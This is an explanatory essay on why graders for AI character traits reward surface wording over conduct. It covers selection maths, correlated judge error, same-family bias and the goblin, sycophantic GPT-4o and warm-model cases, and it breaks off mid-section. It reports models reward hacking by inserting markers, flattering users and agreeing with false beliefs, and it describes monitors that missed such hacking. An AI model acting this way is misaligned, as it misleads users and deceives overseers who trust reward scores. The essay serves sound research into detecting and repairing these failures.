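A disposition is a pattern across situations, and a grader usually scores one answer in one situation. Suppose a curious model would ask about earlier years in 80% of conversations like the one about speed cameras, while an incurious model with a good grounding in statistics would ask in 60%. A grader that starts with even odds between the two and then reads the question should raise its estimate that the model is curious from 50% to only 57%. If the model passed ten unrelated tests of this kind, the estimate should reach about 95%. (The 80% and 60% are invented, but the general point follows from what a disposition is and needs no experiment.)

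A grader in training judges how curious an answer is, or which of two answers is more curious, rather than making this estimate. Its most plentiful evidence is the wording. Relying on the wording would do little harm if it always matched conduct, or if graders discounted wording that adds nothing.

Preference models seem to give the signs of a trait too much weight. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied features such as excessive length, using pairs of answers that were the same except that one exaggerated a feature. In a separate analysis, the features correlated positively with the choices of trained preference models (+0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12). These were general features of style, so the result is indirect evidence about the signs of a particular trait.

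### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

A grader can care more about conduct than markers and still mostly select for markers. Suppose a judge scores the curiosity of an answer as

score = 0.8T + 0.4M

where T measures conduct, such as looking for whatever could change the conclusion, and M measures surface markers, such as enthusiasm. T and M vary independently from answer to answer. Both follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero, but T has a standard deviation of 0.3 and M has one of 1. The policy writes 16 answers, and the developer trains it on the one with the highest score.

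The variance of the scores is 0.8² × 0.3² + 0.4² × 1² = 0.0576 + 0.16 = 0.2176, so their standard deviation is 0.466. The highest of 16 normally distributed values averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 0.82. Conduct accounts for 26% of the variance (0.0576 / 0.2176) and so for 26% of the winning score, or about 0.22. Dividing this by the weight of 0.8 gives an average rise in T of 0.27. Markers account for the other 0.61, and dividing that by their weight of 0.4 gives an average rise in M of 1.51.

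Markers therefore rise more than five times as far as conduct, although the judge gives conduct twice the weight. Each rises in proportion to its weight times its variance, and that product is 0.072 for conduct and 0.4 for markers. The judge would have to weight conduct about eleven times as heavily as markers for the two to rise equally. The ratio is the same for picking a single winner and for the best policy under the formula behind DPO. That formula multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), which raises conduct (T) by 0.072/β and markers (M) by 0.4/β.

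The result depends heavily on how much conduct varies among the answers:

| Standard deviation of conduct (T) | Average rise in T | Average rise in M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.51 |
| 1.0 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

If conduct varies as much as markers do, the judge selects mainly for conduct, as its weights would suggest. The argument therefore holds only if markers vary more than conduct. That seems likely, because a policy can write "What a fascinating question" without understanding crash statistics, but it has to notice the flaw to give the plain answer. A policy that writes 16 answers to the same message can easily open them in 16 ways, but it may notice the flaw in nearly all of them or in none. The figures of 0.3 and 1 are assumptions, and a developer would have to measure the real ones.

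The choice of messages can make the imbalance worse. Some of Claude 3's messages were about Claude itself. If a user asks an assistant what fascinates it, the assistant has nothing to investigate, so every answer consists of statements about its curiosity, and conduct barely varies, as in the table's first row. The effect on training depends on the share of such questions in the data.

In this example, conduct improves, though much less than the markers do. A developer who tests the trained model may find that it asks slightly better questions and conclude that the reward is working. Conduct gets worse only if it has a strong negative correlation with the markers. With a correlation of −0.8 between T and M, choosing the best of 16 lowers T by 0.17. Such a correlation could arise when answers have to be short and each sentence of enthusiasm displaces a sentence of checking. With a correlation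 of +0.5, T rises by 0.42.

### More of the trait, without limit

A grader comparing answers for curiosity has no set level that counts as enough. Curious conduct often has a natural stopping point, since asking about earlier years a second time achieves nothing. But an answer can always show more enthusiasm by adding another exclamation mark, so a grader that keeps looking for more of the trait may find it only in such markers. This is an inference, and it is weaker when the trait is described well. Under the rewritten description of curiosity, the assistant should not ask a question when the answer wouldn't change how it helps, which gives the grader a reason to mark down excess.

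*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found something similar with checklists in medicine and science. Training produced its largest gains on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Strong judges using the checklists preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original. The evidence linking the gains to the declines is only correlational, but a policy that keeps adding facts to satisfy a checklist behaves much like one that keeps adding enthusiasm.

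A trait has no answer key, so nothing outside the text corrects a mistaken score, and the reward can keep rising while the policy gets no better. In the same rubric study, researchers detected this by comparing the training grader with a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the training reward rose steadily while the panel's score levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end it rejected 65%.

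A better grader helped a great deal. With GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. But both graders made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic without making the required point. The last mistake resembles giving an answer credit for curiosity because it talks about curiosity.

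### Giving a judge a bias on purpose

It is hard to study marker bias in an ordinary training run, because judges have several biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias to the reward. They describe a judge's score as a sum:

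judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In these terms, reward hacking happens when training raises the bias part while true quality stays level or falls.

In the experiments, one judge scored each answer against a rubric, and this clean score served as a proxy for true quality. A second judge added 0.5 if the answer contained one specific marker. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the sum of the two scores and recorded each score separately. They also rated answers themselves at 24 points in training, and their ratings differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

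The researchers tried four kinds of marker: particular words or phrases, reassuring closings, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part layout. They tested each on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell.

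Wang and colleagues dated the start of the hacking to the first step at which the total had diverged from the clean score and the marker had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. The ratio is the odds of finding the marker in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a ratio above 1 means the marker tended to accompany success.

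| Tasks | Marker | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" closing | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a marker often appears in good answers, training on those answers also reinforces the marker, so the policy soon produces it often enough to benefit from the bonus. This is a problem for character training because a surface marker of a trait, by definition, often accompanies the trait.

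But six runs are not many, and the pattern is less reliable than the researchers suggest. They say it also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but at both sizes the "feel free" closing took off much earlier than the three-part layout despite having a lower odds ratio. It took off at step 133 compared with 316 for the smaller bonus, and at step 70 compared with 262 for the larger one. The two markers come from different tasks, which may explain the discrepancy.

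The experiments also support the claim that markers are easy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to include each marker, it included the words every time, the reassuring closings 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the only marker that spread slowly once hacking had begun. The share of answers that used it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

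In the other two combinations, reassuring closings on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it wrote these markers too rarely to be rewarded for them. A biased judge can only reinforce what the policy already writes at least occasionally. An assistant answering questions about its own curiosity probably already writes some signs of curiosity, which a biased judge could then reinforce.

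Hacking also made the models worse at their tasks. On HealthBench's own test, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean score alone. It scored 44.4 with the "feel free" bonus, 43.2 with the bonus for reassuring closings and 36.1 with the one for self-praise. On a test of instruction-following, all three hacked VerInstruct models scored below the original. Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored higher there than the cleanly trained one (10.5 to 8.5), perhaps because the benchmark's judge favored the same patterns.

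The researchers chose both the judge's bias and its size, so the study shows how a policy responds to a biased judge but not how biased ordinary judges are. They used one small policy and tested one bias at a time, whereas a judge of curiosity might overrate enthusiasm, length and follow-up questions at once.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the start of the hacking from the training log. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the name of the marker. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, and measures how often that feature appears at steps in between. It then searches more closely around the steps where the feature becomes common, and reports a starting step with its evidence.

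Across the six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps, while general coding agents with the same logs missed by 198 to 420. A simpler monitor, which read three examples from each of 16 fixed steps, detected nothing in three of the runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and only a comparison over time shows that the policy has started adding the phrase everywhere. The agent costs about five cents a run, but it has only been shown to work on markers with recognisable wording or layout, and it doesn't fix the reward.

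### Why more graders may not help

A developer can average several judges to cancel out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share (correlated grader error).

Suppose each grader's error has variance s², and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r. To find the variance of the average of k graders, add up k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by k². The result simplifies to

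variance of the average error = s² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

Adding graders shrinks only the second term, the variance from errors the graders don't share. With eight independent graders (r = 0), the variance of the average error is 0.125s². If r is 0.6, it is 0.65s², more than five times as large, and no number of graders can reduce it below 0.6s². Eight graders with a correlation of 0.6 reduce the variance as much as about 1.5 independent graders would, since 1/0.65 is 1.54.

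Suppose eight judges score the answers in the earlier example as 0.8T + 0.4M, each with its own random error. Averaging their scores removes most of the random error but leaves the weight on markers at 0.4. The panel would therefore select for both conduct and markers more reliably than one judge would.

Real judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on everyday inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected if the errors had been independent. On the other two inference tests, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

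Stronger judges don't solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges built from five small open models and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 despite coming from three companies' models, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate of any panel's on the main dataset, so a developer shouldn't choose judges for independence alone. But when all three agree that an answer shows curiosity, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of three independent judges would be.

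This also affects how to read the results from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose reference panel was another set of three frontier models. The panel would have missed any mistake it shared with the training grader, so the true share of undeserved credit may be higher than 65%.

Both measurements of shared error used questions with reference answers. To calculate r for warmth or curiosity, a developer would first have to decide whose ratings count as correct. Judges may share more or fewer errors on traits than on those questions, but these studies can't show which.

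### Grading answers from the same family

A model that associates curiosity with "What a fascinating question" will probably use the phrase when it tries to write a curious answer, and give credit for it when it grades one. A policy and a grader from the same model family are likely to share this association because their training is similar. When they do, the policy overuses phrases that the grader scores too highly. Nobody has shown this directly for curiosity, but several studies have found that models favour answers from their own family.

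Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, first tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. A panel of judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not remove it. On medical conversations, the bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. This matters for rewarding character traits because warmth and directness are much closer to communication than to accuracy.

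Judges also favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and never let a judge score its own output. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Controlling for people's opinions of the answers didn't reduce the effect, so better quality probably doesn't explain it.

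Familiarity might explain why judges prefer answers from their own model family. A judge gave each word piece in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave to those in other answers, and adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not call this a cause. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was only weakly related to how predictable the judge found the text, and more closely related to the text's length and the judge's ability to recognise its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

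*Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Evidence on whether judges from the same family share more errors is also mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data with 21 judge configurations, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges in the same family and 0.34 between those in different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one dataset, but on another, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than those from different families. Using a grader from another family is therefore sensible but may add little independence.

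Family preference has a limited effect when every answer in a comparison comes from the same model, as in Claude 3's self-ranking. If the judge adds the same bonus to every answer, the ranking doesn't change, and GRPO cancels the bonus by subtracting the group average. But the judge may still prefer the answers that best match the model's own idea of a curious answer. If that idea includes opening praise, the judge will favour the combined answer about speed cameras over the plain one, even if names are hidden and the group average is subtracted.

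### Is the wording part of the trait?

Sometimes, however, wording and conduct are the same thing. If a user writes that their mother has just died, "I'm so sorry" is part of treating them warmly. A joke consists entirely of words. A grader that rewards such wording may be measuring the trait correctly, and a developer who penalizes it could end up with a cold or humourless assistant.

One way to test this objection is to remove the words, leave the rest of the answer alone, and ask what the user has lost. Most traits have some wording that passes this test and some that fails it:

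| Trait | Removing these words loses something | Removing these words loses little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "I'm so sorry about your mother" | "As someone who truly cares about you" |
| Directness | "No, not yet" | "I'll be straight with you" |
| Humility | "I'm about 60% sure", from a model that is right 60% of the time when it says so | "I might be wrong", in every answer |
| Curiosity | "Did those ten junctions have that many crashes in earlier years too?" | "What a fascinating question!" |

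The objection is strongest for warmth. Kind words can comfort someone even if the assistant does nothing else for them, so a grader should give them some credit. But a warm person also notices when someone wants only a quick fact, and tells a friend about a serious mistake even if the news is unwelcome. Adding reassurance to every answer is a poor substitute for this. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, reassuring closings were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful health answers, and rewarding them eliminated most of the improvement the model would have gained from training. HealthBench's criteria cover communication as well as accuracy, so helpful reassurance could have earned credit.

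Much the same is true of humour. A good joke doesn't depend on anything else the assistant does, so a grader can see all of it. But laughing emojis don't make a response funny, and a playful assistant also has to recognise when a user doesn't want a joke.

The objection holds in part for directness. Putting the verdict in the first sentence is a matter of wording, but it is also much of what being direct means, and a grader can check it in one answer with reasonable confidence. Announcing one's own honesty is different, as the blunt answer about the café showed. A grader also can't tell from one answer whether the assistant would be as direct with a user who clearly hoped for a yes.

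Humility is harder to classify because an assistant can express uncertainty only in words, but those words help only if it sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. A grader can't tell that from one answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long answers while training Llama 3.2 3B. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers think this happens because a reward model relies on several related surface features, so when a developer suppresses one, the policy exploits another. Developers can check humility in a way they can't check most traits, by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy over many questions.

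The objection mostly fails for curiosity. If the assistant leaves out "What a fascinating question!", the user loses a little friendliness but gets just as much help with the argument. A developer may still want the assistant to show delight, as Anthropic's description of curiosity suggests, but it would be clearer to ask for enthusiasm separately and decide how much they want.

Even for warmth, the objection justifies only some of the wording a grader might reward. The first "I'm so sorry" in a reply comforts a grieving user, but a fourth probably doesn't. A judge looking for the warmer of two replies may still prefer the one with four.

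## Three cases where a rewarded trait went wrong

OpenAI has twice described how a change to its rewards gave ChatGPT an unwanted habit. In 2025, an update meant to improve the default personality led the assistant to flatter people and encourage impulsive decisions. In 2026, the company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful personality. In the third case, University of Oxford researchers found that training models to sound warm made them less accurate. They used fine-tuning instead of a reward, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about reward training.

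These failures need different repairs. "Goblin" was a superficial word choice, and deleting it usually leaves an answer just as useful. Deleting the compliments from GPT-4o's flattering answers wouldn't have been enough, because the advice itself had changed to please the user. The warm models stated more falsehoods, although the researchers had tried to keep the facts in the training examples unchanged.

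### ChatGPT's goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the instructions for it, which describe an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" with a passion for truth, science and critical thinking. The mentor must undercut pretension with playful language, and acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The published part doesn't mention goblins. It combines a disposition (critical thinking) with a manner (playful language), and a grader can spot the manner far more easily in a single answer.

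The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. It checked the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed it a few times and asked colleagues to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

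The company and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 26.7 times the average and about 78 times the rate for all other responses.

The instructions alone could explain some of that gap, since a model told to be playful will probably use stranger metaphors. But mentions of goblins seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

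### What the audit compared

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out.

Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet total is wrong. One answer is "A cell in that column holds text, so the sum skips it." Another is "A little goblin is hiding in that column: one cell holds text, so the sum skips it." If the Nerdy reward scores the first answer 7 and the second 8, the uplift from mentioning the goblin is 1.

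OpenAI found a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. This figure counts every dataset with an uplift equally, however small the uplift, and doesn't measure how often the goblin answer won individual comparisons.

The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward were unbiased and each dataset was equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of the 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a bias, though somewhat weaker than the 1.3% suggests, because OpenAI picked out this reward after seeing the results. A rate of 76.2% across more datasets would be stronger evidence.

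The answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so they could have been rewarded for their general playfulness rather than for the goblins. Scoring the same answer with and without the goblin, changing nothing else, would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

For training, the distinction hardly matters, because a high score makes "goblin" more likely either way. It matters more for the repair. If the reward favours whimsical metaphors in general, a developer who stops it from favouring goblins may get raccoons instead. OpenAI did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's later tics, which suggests that the habit was broader than two words. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

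### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins more often without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, using invented figures, if the rate with the instructions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, the rate without them might have risen from 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800. The habit can therefore spread everywhere but still look specific to one personality, because it remains much rarer without the instructions.

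Some spread is unsurprising because the same weights produce the answers for every personality. An update that makes "goblin" more likely under one set of instructions can also make it more likely under others, and the Nerdy reward did not discourage the word under the others.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers, including their verbal tics, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This made the next model more likely to mention goblins from the start, and its answers could spread the habit further.

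GPT-5.5 fits this explanation. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are left out. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing both words. OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without those examples, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the loop and how much from the earlier spread between personalities.

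OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. If its users had switched to personalities with the ordinary rate of goblin mentions, this alone would have removed about two-thirds of all such mentions. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 kept the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed it as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This stops the model from using the words without changing what it learned. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

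OpenAI's account leaves out several facts that a developer would need to judge how serious the bias was. It doesn't give the size of the uplift or the number of datasets. It also doesn't give the share of answers that mentioned goblins, so these answers could still have been very rare after a rise of 175%. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the Nerdy reward came from a preference model, a judge with a rubric, or something else. The company shows convincingly that a reward for a trait favoured a surface marker, but it doesn't show why this grader did so.

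It also doesn't report whether the reward made Nerdy better at critical thinking. The model may have improved at that while also mentioning goblins more often, as in the earlier calculation where selection raised conduct a little and markers a lot.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

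*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations, says the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second and longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

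OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on earlier conversations, and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

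A small change in weights can have this effect. Take a user who wants to spend £40,000 in savings on opening a café. An honest answer warns that the rent could use up most of the money in the first year. A flattering one praises the user's courage and tells them to sign the lease. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9.

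| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer takes the lead once user ratings have more than a third of the weight. Training can then magnify a narrow lead. Under the formula behind DPO, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of e^(lead/β). If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.05, it would end up giving the flattering answer about 8% of the time with a 20% weight on ratings, and about 77% of the time with a 40% weight. (All these scores and weights are invented. OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

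A thumbs-up records that a user approved of an answer when they read it, which may be before they act on it. OpenAI wrote that it uses such ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles, which include being supportive. But a user who hears what they hoped to hear may feel supported whether or not the advice is good, so their approval only sometimes means that the answer supported them. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

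OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company did not report training a version of the update without the user ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Why OpenAI's checks missed the flattery

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, a case of correlated grader error in which the graders are people. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use, so an answer that wins approval through flattery can do well in both training and testing.

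OpenAI's safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, and the person at risk here was an ordinary user asking for advice. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

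OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its launch process measured it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a simple test. It marks each answer only for whether it agrees with the user, regardless of whether it is true, and counts agreement as sycophancy when the user has signalled a false belief, even if people like the answer. This works for factual mistakes, but it's harder to apply to a café plan, where someone first has to decide whether the user is wrong.

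Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. The company planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and describe each update's known limitations. These commitments address the faulty launch decision as well as the reward, which is sensible because a company can't predict every way ratings can be misleading.

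In its first explanation, OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and would let users choose from several default personalities. Offering a choice reduces the pressure to find one personality that pleases everyone, but each added personality needs its own training. Nerdy was one of the personalities ChatGPT later offered.

### Training models to sound warm

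OpenAI's accounts describe what happened after several changes to a large product, so they can't isolate the effect of any one trait. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed one trait, warmth, and measured the effect on accuracy. Nature published their study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026, after a preprint in 2025.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They told it to show empathy, reassure users, validate their feelings and write informally. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes these instructions. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals.

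They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether an answer was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". People also rated the fine-tuned models' answers as warmer. Warmth levelled off after two passes through the data, so the researchers compared the models at that point with the originals.

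Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether an answer leads users to infer good intentions, which is different from a disposition to act in the user's interest. They trained for and measured warm wording, so their experiment shows what happens when a developer trains a model to sound warm.

The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 points.

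The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

In their example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees. (The paper's abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages for unmodified questions.)

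### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended trait, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

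In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones. Instructing the original models to be warm also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less reliable.

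Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this control is incomplete. A cold rewrite also changes the style, and a more direct style might improve accuracy enough to hide damage from fine-tuning. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned one set of models on the original answers and another on warm versions.

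Training on the original answers lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. On the three question sets that both studies report in comparable form (general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine), accuracy across the three models fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the short factual questions used in the tests.

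This objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. Two of the three models it relies on have only eight billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues left their own small models out of the cold control. In small models, much of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning alone is harder to accept as an explanation for the gap between the warm and cold versions of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o, because both versions learned from the same conversations.

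Some of the reply's own results also suggest that warmth can do harm, though the problem seems to be less warmth itself than warmth where it doesn't suit the subject. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset that matched their tests more closely. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers that were all warm and another whose tone varied by subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its own beliefs, all three models did worse after training on the uniformly warm answers, scoring 27%, 22% and 55% compared with 42%, 51% and 62%.

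### From fine-tuning to rewards

Ibrahim and colleagues used no reward, and no grader preferred a false answer to a true one. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a grader scoring warmth would favour agreement, or how far a model would go to get a high score from that grader. They acknowledge that other ways of making a model warm might have different effects.

It does suggest that, in these models, warm wording is connected with agreeing. The researchers attribute this to people often softening the truth or avoiding contradiction to protect a relationship, so that warmth and agreement appear together in the text that models learn from. A reward for warmth adjusts the same kind of weights and could strengthen both.

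Reinforcement learning might make the problem worse, because the model trains on answers it generates itself. Some will agree with a user's mistake, and a judge that scores agreement as warmth will reward them. The fine-tuning examples, by contrast, were supposed to preserve the facts. But with reinforcement learning, a developer can also score accuracy in the same run and penalize warm answers that are wrong, a penalty that imitating examples doesn't provide.

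Putting accuracy first can make a model less warm. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations designed to reveal either sycophancy or a failure to give users the validation they needed. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructions to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven significantly more likely to withhold validation. In a smaller test on four models, instructions that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect on two.

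Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

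## Checking and repairing a trait reward

OpenAI audited the Nerdy reward only after the model had learned to mention goblins. A developer can test a reward before training starts by changing one thing in an answer and scoring both versions.

### The paired-edit test

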